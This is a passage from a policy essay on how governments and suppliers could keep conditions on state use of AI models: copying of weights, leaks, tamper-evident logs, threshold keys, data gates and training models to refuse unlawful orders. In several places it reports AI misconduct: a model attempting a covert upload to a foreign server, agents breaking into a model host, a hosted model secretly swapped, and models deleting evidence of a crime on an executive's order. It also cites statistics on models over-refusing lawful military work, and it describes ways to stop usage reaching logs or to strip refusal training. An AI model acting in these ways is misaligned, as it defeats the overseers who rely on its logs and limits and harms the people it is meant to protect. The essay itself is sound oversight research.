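The falling share makes only some kinds of abuse harder to find. If a share *p* of the files is improper and inspectors read *n* files, the chance of finding at least one improper file is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which doesn't depend on the total number of files. A fault that affects 1 percent of files is therefore as easy to find among 5 million as among 5,000. But an official who targets particular people doesn't need more victims when the agency's workload grows. President Yoon's list had 14 names. A list like that is harder to find among more files,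 and the hundred analysts who might have noticed it are gone. To inspect 1 percent again, the agency's overseers would have to read 50,000 files a day, a thousand times as many as now.

### Why nobody can take a copy back

A donor that regrets supplying armored vehicles can ask for them back, or stop sending parts and wait for them to break down. But if a state body returns a disk of model weights, the supplier still doesn't know how many copies exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about published models. Hosting sites can delete them, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved the file still has it.

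In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of the code behind Claude Code, its programming tool, according to Fortune (2026). Users soon made some 82,000 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, while the company's takedown notices covered 8,100 of them, according to Ratner's *Anthropic's Spectacular Hypocrisy on Code, Copyright, and the Public Domain*. The leak did not include Claude's weights, which far fewer people could have run, though an army or an intelligence service could.

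A retained copy also weakens the threat to cut off access. Let *F* be what the supplier's model is worth to a state body, *c* what it costs the body to obey the condition, and *A* what its outside option is worth. If it obeys, it ends up with *F* − *c*. If it refuses and loses access, it ends up with *A*. The threat works only if the first is larger, which means that

*F* − *A* > *c*.

Suppose again, using invented values, that the supplier's model is worth *F* = 100 to a state body and that complying with the supplier's conditions loses it *c* = 20. If the outside option is worth *A* = 70, the body gains 30 by keeping the supplier's model, which is more than it loses by complying, so it does better to comply. If the outside option is worth 95, the gain is only 5, and the body will refuse. The threat of losing access stops working once *A* reaches 80.

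A state body that has a model installed can keep using its copy if the supplier withdraws access. On the first day, that copy is as good as the supplier's. Suppose it then loses 5 percent of its relative value each month as newer models appear. Its value falls from 100 to 95 after one month, 81 after four and 77 after five, so the supplier's threat to withdraw access is empty for about five months. A state body that intends to break a condition would do so during that period.

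The formula also suggests what a grantor can do about a strong outside option. It can ask for less, since a condition that costs 3 to obey would hold even at *A* = 95. This fits the UN's mixed results in Congo. A legislature, unlike a software company, can also add a penalty that the body can't escape by changing models, such as a budget cut. A penalty worth 20 would make the threat work at *A* = 95 as well.

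The formula leaves out some factors that decided the real cases. It assumes that the grantor will carry out its threat, which the State Department rarely did with Israel. It also assumes that the body cares only about capability, but the Pentagon also cared about who had the final say.

### How good is the outside option?

An open-weight model sets a floor under *A* because nobody can withdraw it, whereas rival companies can change their terms. Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests and finding the older closed model that scored about as well as the open one. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index of many benchmarks and lists the results in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, as in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Decoder's *China is falling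 behind in the AI race* covers CAISI's earlier evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

| Source | What it compared | How far open models lagged |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
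| The Decoder, on CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

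The estimates vary partly because of the tests. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which inflates their models' scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed well below its developer's claims on a software test that nobody outside the agency had seen, so I trust the longer estimates somewhat more.

The difference affects whether a threat to cut off access works. At the invented rate of 5 percent a month, a model four months behind is worth 81 and the threat fails, while a model eight months behind is worth 66 and the threat works. Some published estimates imply that the threat would fail, and others that it would work.

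A lag measured in months also hides how much the gap varies by task. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before the planned release of its weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it beat GLM-5.2 but did not run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. An agency that wants to break into well-defended networks therefore loses a lot without the leading models. But open-weight models could summarize location records and shopping histories well before 2026, so withholding the best model would hardly hinder an agency from profiling five million residents.

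State bodies that use open-weight models can also avoid the supplier's safeguards. CAISI notes that users who host such a model themselves can get around its protections. The White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

Governments can narrow this option for their own agencies. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that the AI company Cohere has asked governments to clarify whether such restrictions cover a Chinese model running on a government's own computers. Cohere sells competing models to governments, but its question is a good one because a rule about products may not cover a downloaded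 model file.

### Theft and leaks

A rifle stolen from an armory arms one person and leaves a gap on the rack, whereas a hacking tool can be copied for many people while the original stays in place. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Windows that the NSA had kept secret.

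Once the NSA realized that the Shadow Brokers had its hacking tool EternalBlue, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. The group published the tool in April. On May 12, criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected computers in at least 150 countries, according to Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017). Another destructive attack, NotPetya, used EternalBlue in June. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft* contrasts such tools with physical weapons, which thieves have to transport and can't replicate for thousands of criminal groups.

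Former White House officials disagreed about the lesson. Rob Knake told CyberScoop that the policy was sound and that the NSA had failed to protect its tools. Ari Schwartz sided with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who blamed governments for stockpiling flaws. Knake's reading is more worrying for conditions on AI, because an agency can follow every rule about how it uses a capability and still lose it to people who ignore those rules.

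The warning to Microsoft limited the damage. Schneier points out in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* that WannaCry reached only computers without the patch. Stolen model weights would have no such remedy, because a model doesn't depend on one repairable flaw. Defenders could fix the weaknesses the model found, but they would have to be quick. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

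No theft of a closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But weights have leaked after developers shared them with authorized users. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week a download link was circulating on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. A defense ministry with an installed model also has employees who could leak it. Armed guards and classified networks make a leak less likely than it was for Meta, but each additional site and contractor adds people who could copy the weights.

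Theft by a determined state would be harder to rule out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks protecting model weights against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

Unauthorized access to a hosted model is easier to end than access to copied weights. In April 2026 outsiders began using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking skills. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for a contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from earlier leaks about Anthropic's habits. The Next Web reported that Anthropic found no evidence that they had got beyond the contractor's systems. Closing that route ends such access because the intruders never held the weights.

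### One set of rules, one set of flaws

Soldiers with the same training still behave differently. In Seoul, some officers refused Yoon's orders, some stalled and many obeyed. Copies of one model share the same training, so if one copy follows or breaks a rule, the others tend to do the same.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plot needs ten officials, each with an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If ten copies of one model do the jobs instead, and the model has a 20 percent chance of rejecting that kind of order, the copies will all reject it or all obey, so the chance that the plot meets no refusal rises to 80 percent. Real officials influence each other and real copies see different instructions, so the true gap would be smaller. This uniformity can also help a state, because a model that reliably refuses unlawful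 orders refuses them in every barracks, including those with the worst commanders.

It is hard to know which kind of model the state has. In October 2026, Cohere reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). Outside researchers thought the behavior was probably left over from messy training, and no data escaped. But a flaw that rare could still appear up to 50 times a day in the hypothetical agency's 5 million files, and inspectors who read 50 files a day would again wait years to see it.

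A single intrusion can also change every user's model at once. In November 2026 an attacker replaced the DeepSeek model hosted by the company Prime Intellect with a version that refused almost nothing, and customers used it for 53 hours. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that scores on capability tests did not change, so a customer who tested only whether the model still worked would not have noticed the swap.

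Forethought warns that a few compromised systems could supply an entire AI workforce, and recommends that armies buy from several independent suppliers. Doing so restores some of the variety that human officials naturally provide, but it costs more, and models trained on similar data may still share flaws.

### What stays scarce

Someone who copies a model still needs a computer to run it, and criminals value computing power enough to steal it. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over other people's models and leaves the owners with the bill. Scarce chips limit how many copies someone can run more than whether they can run one at all, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

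Data is even scarcer for the uses that threaten people most. A model can't profile residents whose records the agency doesn't have, and a legislature can decide who may buy or combine those records, regardless of which model is used to analyze them.

Weights also need upkeep, and connecting a model to an agency's files and programs takes staff and time. Both lower the value of an outside option. If an open-weight model is worth 85 but the agency loses 10 in work by switching to it, the model's value in the formula is 75, and the threat to cut off access works again until the switch is complete.

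### Checks can multiply too

Overseers can copy software as easily as the agencies they watch can. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, Hugging Face's investigators used a model to read the attack logs and finished in hours what would usually take days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models had refused the work because the logs looked like an attack, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Linford's *Hugging Face malware scan shows the power of looking inside* (2026) reports that a November scan of 3.27 million public model repositories found five that hid malware, and that the work produced a free scanner anybody can run.

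If the invented agency's inspectors had 1,000 model copies that each read 500 files a day, they could cover 500,000 files, or 10 percent of the day's total. Even if the software recognized only half of the improper files it read, the chance of finding at least one of the day's 50 improper files would rise from 0.05 percent to about 92 percent.

False alarms then limit how much the inspectors can check. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of proper files, the inspectors receive 5,000 a day but have time for only 50. They would need a false alarm rate of about one in 10,000, or many more people. Auditing software also needs the agency's logs, which an agency that resists inspection will not want to hand over. Forethought adds that auditors may have weaker models than the body they examine, or less access to the model's workings. If auditors use copies of the agency's model, those copies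 may have the same blind spots.

### Checks first, or is it too late?

Copying strengthens the case for building checks first. In Sierra Leone, oversight could grow during the years it took to train recruits, but an agency that adds 10,000 model copies in a week leaves no time for that. The grantor also has the most leverage before it delivers the weights, because afterwards the state body can use its copy for months without fear of losing much. Forethought concludes that protections against AI-enabled coups have to be in place by the time the capability exists.

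Withholding a capability delays access only briefly. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window for defenders to prepare, and puts it at four to seven months for hacking. Security sector reform takes a decade or more. A supplier that holds out for independent courts will see its customer download something almost as good long before those courts exist, and the customer will then have a model with no supplier to set conditions. Waiting can also hurt legitimate users. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. These companies have products to sell, but Hugging Face's investigators had just run into that shortage.

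Both arguments are right about different checks. Nobody can build an independent judiciary in six months, but in that time a legislature can require complete logs, fund auditing software and name the people who will read its findings. It makes sense to demand these measures before a state body runs a model at scale. Slower reforms need leverage that lasts longer than a lead in model quality. The most likely sources are control over access to personal data and over money for computing power, because an agency can't download either one.

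## Which technical means can keep a condition in force?

The United States has used physical controls to limit its own armed forces' use of nuclear weapons, first leaving the warheads with a civilian agency and later fitting them with coded locks. A condition on government access to AI needs similar technical support, because a written rule is weakest when the user is in a hurry or dishonest.

### Nuclear custody and coded locks

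The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of developing and producing nuclear weapons and keeping custody of them in peacetime. The president could order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed services. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961), written for President Kennedy's national security adviser, gives a short history of what happened next. In 1950 some non-nuclear parts went to bases in Britain. In 1951 President Truman authorized a further transfer, which the AEC's chairman described as the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" for part of the war reserve. President Eisenhower added the matching nuclear components in 1953. From 1956 the AEC could name military officers as its custodians, and the transfer plan for 1960 and 1961 left it with less than 10 percent of the stockpile.

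This history condenses a paper by the AEC, which wanted to keep custody of the warheads and lost it, so it gives the losing side's view. But it shows that civilian custody ended gradually, without any vote to end it. Presidents approved each transfer because the armed services wanted warheads close at hand, and each request was reasonable enough on its own.

By the early 1960s many warheads were at bases in Europe, some of them assigned to allied forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Kennedy's order to put locks on all nuclear weapons held for NATO commands, whether American or allied troops would use them. Most would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. As a stopgap, some bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The program would cost about $23 million and finish by August 1964. The Joint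 Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Officials renamed the locks from Prescribed Action Links to Permissive Action Links, which sounded less restrictive.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock on a weapon might do, in order of difficulty: stop a deranged individual, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and make the weapon useless to anyone who seized it. He judged that the available locks would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. They could not fully protect a seized weapon until engineers built one that destroyed itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock.

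Wiesner also argued that locks need not reduce readiness. Any level of command could hold the number, and in an emergency headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field, whose weapon would then be as ready as an unlocked one. The idea soon spread beyond Europe. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a document from August 1963 on a lock for Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States.

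The locks kept control with the president, so they did nothing to limit a president who gave a bad order. Conditions on AI have to cover that case, since in South Korea the unlawful orders came from the president. Who holds the key therefore matters more for AI than it did for warheads.

Software is also harder to lock than a warhead. A thief who tampers with a warhead may destroy the only one he has, but someone who copies locked model weights can attack one copy and keep the rest. A warhead's lock controls only detonation, while a model does thousands of tasks a day, and an abusive request can look like office work. Plutonium is scarce, so a thief who couldn't unlock a warhead had no easy substitute, whereas someone locked out of a model can download an open-weight one.

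### Keeping the model on someone else's computers

Hosted access comes closest to civilian custody because the host keeps the weights and can screen or end the use. The technique is mature, and OpenAI's arrangement with the military uses it for classified work.

Whoever hosts the model controls access to it, but a supplier that wants its next contract has a reason not to monitor use too closely. A civilian agency with cleared staff could instead run the model for the army, much as the Atomic Energy Commission kept custody of nuclear warheads, and answer to the legislature for how it granted access. The army would then use the model, while the agency could cut off its access.

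The AEC's experience suggests that such an arrangement would erode gradually. A drone or submarine that loses its connection cannot use a hosted model, so the armed services would always have a good case for installing some models themselves, and later for installing more. Users can also get around a host's restrictions by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests or by doing the work on a different model.

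### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Forethought proposes that US agencies log all their use of AI and that the law treat the logs as federal records. Software would automatically flag suspicious entries to an oversight body, such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. Forethought would also expand GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security agencies and make it easier for whistleblowers there to talk to Congress.

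An ordinary log is only as honest as its administrator. A tamper-evident log adds a short fingerprint to each entry, which a standard mathematical function computes from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the function. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the agency must send its latest fingerprint to an inspector every hour on the hour, an official who wants to erase a request made at 10:20 has until 11:00. After that, the altered log will not match the fingerprint the inspector holds. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the entries, so a court could store it without handling secrets, and only people who read the entries need a security clearance.

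The mathematics of fingerprinting log entries is decades old, and the remaining difficulties are mostly institutional. Forethought notes that some groups are already trying to audit companies that use a lot of AI labor, and wants those methods adapted for classified work. Somebody also needs the authority to demand the log and the time to read it. A fingerprint proves that nobody changed an entry, but it cannot show that the log is complete, because an official could run an installed model outside the logging software. Inspectors can look for unlogged use by comparing the log with the electricity and chip time the computers used.

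### Approval by several offices

For the most serious uses, a system can require approval from several offices before it acts. Forethought suggests this for autonomous weapons, along with a limit on how much autonomous force one person can command. It also suggests geofencing, which stops a weapon from working in certain places. All three measures are meant to make the weapons harder to use against domestic opponents.

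Cryptography can enforce the agreement without relying on a form with two signatures. Suppose the secret code is 7, and any two of three offices should be able to recover it. A technician draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each office one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two offices can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One office alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides the secret completely from a single holder.

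The method is mature, but it works only if the offices holding the keys are independent. If the president can dismiss all three holders, the president effectively controls all three keys. The offices should also use their keys to approve actions, such as releasing a weapon or opening a database. If they use them to unlock the weights, the state body then has a readable file and no longer needs their consent.

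The hardest step is deciding which uses count as grave. An agency could describe profiling every resident as a routine data-quality exercise, so the list of grave uses has to be in law or in the software, and the agency must not be able to edit it.

### Approved hardware and expiring licenses

A supplier can also try to keep some control over an installed model by encrypting the weights before delivery. Each approved chip has a secret built in at the factory, which it uses to prove its identity and what software it is running. A key server checks that proof and releases the decryption key to that chip alone, under a license that lasts perhaps 30 days. The chip erases the key when the license expires unless the server has renewed the license.

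O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest in the law review article *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI chips could refuse to run uncertified AI agents, much as the iPhone's hardware lets Apple control which apps people can install. They also suggest that Congress could require the government to use only such chips. They think hardware is easier to govern than other parts of AI because it is easy to detect and count, governments can deny people access to it, and few companies make it.

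An expiring license would restore much of the leverage that a supplier loses on delivery. In the earlier invented example, a 30-day license would force the state body to fall back on its outside option within a month instead of after about five months.

The main objection is that a license could run out during a war because the key server was down or its owner was in a dispute with the government. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum already opposes letting a company hold such a switch, so a US supplier probably could not hold this key. A public body could hold it instead, such as an inspector general together with a court. This arrangement would need an emergency procedure like Wiesner's, in which an officer in the field could renew the license for a few days and the key holders would learn of it at once.

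Server chips that can prove what software they are running are already on sale. It is much less certain that they would withstand attack by an owner with a state laboratory, physical possession and plenty of time. The protection also ends if one readable copy of the weights leaks, or if the state body requires unencrypted weights as part of the deal.

### Gates on data and computing power

Controls on data are effective even if a government agency has an unrestricted copy of the best model. The agency's records sit behind a gateway, a program that checks each query before returning anything. If the gateway requires a judge's approval for each named person, a model can help an analyst with one suspect, but profiling five million residents would take five million approvals. Whoever approves queries, ideally a court, holds the key to the gateway.

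Such gates exist, but they need careful design. Under Section 702, for example, filters let analysts get around the approval rules. A gate also fails if the agency exports the whole database or buys similar records from a broker. Data is as easy to copy as model weights, so the gate has to be in place before a bulk copy leaves the database.

Computing power limits how much a model can do. The 10,000 model copies in the earlier example read 5 million files a day, or 500 each. With chips for only 200 copies, the agency could read 100,000 files a day, and profiling five million residents from one file each would take 50 days. A legislature can set such a limit through the budget, and inspectors can count the chips. But the limit doesn't protect a short list of targets, because following 14 people takes very little computing power. The agency may also be able to rent more computing power from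 a commercial cloud.

### Training a model to refuse unlawful orders

A developer can also train the model to refuse certain orders, and the effects of that training remain when the weights are moved. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require this of AI agents in sensitive government work, and they have in mind future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Without it, they argue, governments could end up with "AI henchmen", which serve their bosses loyally and avoid crimes only when the boss might get caught. A law-following agent would refuse to obey illegal orders or take illegal shortcuts to a lawful goal.

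They start with government because lawsuits are a weak check there. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner who was rude to a guard, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same, the threat of prison can't deter it, and the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the relevant US civil rights law covers only "persons" and the state itself may be immune.

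O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose testing AI agents before deployment and letting an agency use only those that reach a minimum score. They compare this to the rules that generally keep convicted felons out of the FBI and the armed forces.

They also argue that it is more legitimate to bind these agents to laws passed by a democratic legislature than to moral principles from outside the law. That answers part of the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic, since elected lawmakers would set the limits. But a US supplier that added such limits without a statute might be taking a risk under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate". Current law also doesn't clearly require the limits. Davidson, a co-author of the report on AI-enabled coups, argued in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP) that it might now be completely legal to program military robots simply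 to obey the commander in chief.

#### Which laws, and whose reading of them

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers compensation for harm, and don't ask an agent to obey every law. They leave open whether an agent should sometimes take an action that may be illegal, since people do and the law partly develops that way.

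An army's agents would also have to follow the law of war, which relies on judgments that are hard to write down. For example, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in fighting, but states often consider direct participation "largely undefinable", according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

Someone has to decide what the chosen laws mean. An agent that relied on its own reading might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it in every office at once. It could instead predict how a court would rule, ignoring illegitimate influences such as a bribed judge. But many rules that bind the executive branch will probably never come before a court.

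US presidents can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If agents must accept these interpretations, a president can make an order acceptable by having a lawyer write a memo. If agents may reject them, software can override the president's lawyers, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require agents to do that. They also worry that a single judge could change the behavior of every agent in the country, so they suggest sending such disputes to panels of randomly chosen judges.

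Court rulings can be hard to predict, as the opposite rulings on Anthropic showed, but the worst orders are often easier to judge. On the night of December 3, 2024, a model could have recognized that soldiers may not drag lawmakers out to stop a vote the constitution provides for, without settling whether Yoon's declaration was valid. Forethought suggests a similar minimum requirement, that government AI not help undermine the constitutional order. This would prevent less than a general duty to follow the law but require much less interpretation.

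#### When refusing is the danger

A model that wrongly refuses can get people killed. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues describes an autonomous weapon that rejects a lawful target, endangering the allies relying on it. A weapon that accepts targets too readily can kill civilians.

Emergencies make both errors more likely because the rules change. In urgent cases, British spying warrants and EU facial recognition searches can take effect before the usual approval. A model that applies only the normal rule would refuse these lawful uses, while one that accepts any claim of an emergency would follow orders from a president who invents one. The model therefore needs a reliable way to check the claim, such as a signed notice from a parliament or court, but communications may be down in an emergency.

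Current models refuse a lot of legitimate military work. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 questions written by US Army veterans to 31 public models. The worst model refused 98.2 percent of them, and even the most helpful answered only two-thirds. The researchers work for a company that makes military models, and the veterans chose questions that might trigger safety refusals, so the figures exaggerate how often a soldier would meet a refusal.

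*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military doctrine, found almost no refusals by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Some other models refused lawful questions about when a crew may fire, apparently reacting to words such as "engage" rather than judging whether an order was legal.

Letting someone other than the person who gave an order override a model's refusal would limit the damage from mistaken refusals. The crew of an air defense battery could overrule a model that refuses to fire at an incoming missile, and the system would automatically report the override to an inspector. No one should be able to override a refusal to move against a parliament.

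#### How models respond to such orders now

Models have refused most reliably when the request is openly wrong. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critique of that proposal, describes a test of eight models on 322 prompts that asked for violations of the law of war. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, but the violations were blatant and the refusals fragile. *The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five leading models on 138 authoritarian requests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent.

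The same models failed almost completely when Hall presented the work as a small change to existing software. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning the database's purpose, and models rarely refused to work on code plainly meant for repression. AI models did the scoring, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judges, but the gap is too large for scoring errors to explain. It matters because government programmers usually see tickets and code, as a model would. Hall also notes the opposite difficulty: a request to streamline content moderation may be ordinary administration or censorship, and a model often cannot tell which.

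Models show a similar weakness when users ask for help gaining power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with requests to gain power by taking it from somebody else. The models refused 23.6 percent of these requests overall, and 41.3 percent when a whole society would lose power. The prompts named no illegal means and some were innocent, so the ideal refusal rate is below 100 percent. The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their refusal rates. More troubling for a government, the answers depended partly on nationality, with American targets getting the least protection. An agent that follows the law should treat targets differently by nationality only where the law does.

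Pressure from a superior is closer to what happened in Seoul. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, told 16 models to monitor a fictional company's messages and obey its chief executive. The messages showed that he had injured a whistleblower, and he then ordered the model to delete them. Twelve models complied in at least half of ten attempts, and four never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the victim every time. This was a single scenario, and some models may have recognized it as a test. Still, the differences between models suggest that a government's choice of model can matter more than the instructions it writes.

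Other experiments support this. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants and found that demands from managers and financial incentives each caused large failures, even when the instructions included the rule. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that giving agents the text of the relevant law and examples of the breaches to avoid raised average compliance only from 31 to 44 percent. The best model reached 70 percent.

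Models can tell lawful tasks from unlawful ones when the law is clear and they have the relevant facts. *Evaluating Contextual Illegality* tested models on routine tasks, such as editing documents or trading shares, that became unlawful because of an investigation or a bankruptcy. The best models consistently did the lawful tasks and refused the unlawful ones, though results varied widely. The four scenarios came from corporate law, and there is far more written guidance on corporate law than on coups.

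A model can also follow rules too rigidly. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar found in *Blind Refusal* (2026) that models refused 75.4 percent of requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models discussed the reasons against the rule in most cases, but often still declined to help. Such a model might refuse to help an official resist an illegitimate decree.

These results come from models that their developers have since replaced, and newer ones may do better. But even if scores improve, a state body could still undo the training in an installed model. FitzGerald and colleagues showed that someone who holds a model's weights can remove many of its refusals with little loss of other skills. An inspector would therefore have to check that the model in use is still the one that passed the test, for example by comparing fingerprints of the two files.

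Refusal may also not be enough to stop a coup. In the AXRP interview, Davidson argued that a plotter might need only about 10 percent of automated forces if the other 90 percent did nothing. Having loyal machines actively resist would be much more dangerous, since a model that misread the situation would then be using force on its own judgment.

The table shows where each means works. A stolen copy here means readable weights in the hands of someone outside the state body.

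| Means | Hosted access | Installed model | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting by a supplier or third party | Yes, while the host is willing to act | No | No |
| Tamper-evident logs | Yes, if an inspector can read them | Only for use that passes through the logging software | No |
| Approval by several offices | Yes | Yes, if it controls the weapon or database | Only for weapons and databases the thief still has to reach |
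| Approved hardware or an expiring license | Rarely needed | Yes, unless the owner defeats the chip | No, though it protects a file stolen while encrypted |
| Gate on data | Yes | Yes | Yes, for records that have not also leaked |
| Gate on computing power | Yes | Limits scale | Limits scale, if the thief cannot rent or steal chips |
| Training to refuse unlawful orders | Yes, against open requests | Until the holder removes it | Until the thief removes it |

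## How could access be granted in stages?

Logs, data gates and expiring licenses can keep a limit in place, but someone still has to decide when to relax it. A grantor can split a capability into stages and open each one only after tests show that the check on it works. The evidence on sequencing somewhat supports this approach, since the countries that made lasting progress mostly built capacity and checks together.

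Suppose that the police intelligence service of a democracy with five million residents asks for a model that links phone locations, card payments and street camera footage, so that it can find terrorists and organized criminals before they act. The legislature passes a law that grants access in four stages. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Stage | What the service may do | Check that must already work | Evidence that it works | What closes the stage |
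|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed cases | Run the model on records from 200 finished investigations | An inspectorate that receives every log entry and can demand any record | Inspectors find faults that a separate team hid in the log, and records reach them within two working days | Any use outside the log |
| 2. Named suspects | Link one person's records for 60 days | A court that rules on each name | Judges reject flawed applications that testers mix in with real ones | A search without approval, or too many flawed applications getting through |
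| 3. Contacts | Add up to 50 people whom a suspect has called or met | A complaints body that can read files and order deletion | The body upholds complaints from volunteers who agreed to an improper search | Use for a crime the law doesn't list, or a deletion order that the service ignores |
| 4. Unknown persons | Search everybody's records for someone who fits a pattern | Auditors who work for the legislature and can test the model | Auditors rerun past searches and get the same results | More people in the results than the judge allowed |

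The stages are ordered by how many people under no suspicion have records that the model accesses. No stage lets the service profile every resident. A civilian agency hosts the model. Phone companies, banks and cities keep their own records, and the model can reach those records only through a gateway.

German law already grades police analysis in a similar way. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the summary of its ruling on Hesse and Hamburg, ties the severity of an analysis partly to how intrusively the police collected the data. According to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023), the court would allow such software only in cases of "identifiable danger".

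Testing the model on closed cases shows the police whether it would have found the people they eventually convicted, and how many innocent people it would have pointed to. Even this stage needs an overseer from the start. In Bavaria, a police analysis platform held real people's data for months, and the state's data protection officer learned of it from the press, according to heise online's *Police Data Analysis*. The law in the example would forbid loading any record until the inspectorate confirms that it is receiving the log.

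The list of crimes in the contacts stage guards against use gradually widening. Bavarian politicians justified their platform by the need to stop terrorist attacks and other serious threats, and DW reports that police used it after the 2024 attack on the Israeli consulate in Munich. But heise online's *Palantir* reports that police used it nearly 100 times in about eight months, including for some property crimes. A burglary gang may warrant such a search, but the legislature should decide that.

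Searching for unknown people is the most useful stage and the most dangerous. If 2,000 phones were near a bombing, a search for them returns 2,000 people, nearly all innocent. If a second bomb goes off elsewhere, also with 2,000 phones nearby, and people move independently, the expected number of innocent people at both places is 5,000,000 × (2,000 ÷ 5,000,000)², or 0.8. But people don't move independently. If both bombs hit the same commuter line and a tenth of the people at one station also pass the other, a search for phones near both bombings returns 200 people. The judge should therefore set a maximum number of matches in advance, and the gateway should report how many matches there are before it releases any names.

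When a stage closes, the service returns to the stage below and has to pass the test again. The law should be more lenient toward mistakes the service reports promptly than toward mistakes it hides. If every mistake closed a stage, officers would learn to leave mistakes out of the log.

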